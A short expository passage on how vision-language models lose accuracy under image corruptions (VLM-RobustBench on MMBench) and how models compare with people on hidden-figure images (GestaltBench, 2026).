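Recent models that answer questions about images still lose a lot of accuracy under some corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench* measures this loss as a share of the accuracy that the image adds over the question alone. On MMBench, the worst corruption, strong upsampling, removed 65.6% of that added accuracy, and strong elastic transformation removed 53.8%. These results do not show whether people would do better on the same images.

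*GestaltBench* (2026) does compare models with people, but on hidden figures instead of corruptions. Across 12 families of images, people's median accuracy was 67.1%, while no model's median exceeded 8.2%. In one family, though, the best model scored 88.2% and people scored 71.4%. As with LAION-C, whether people or models do better depends largely on the kind of image. None of these 2026 results compares the newest models with people on ordinary blur, where people's lead was clearest in the earlier studies.
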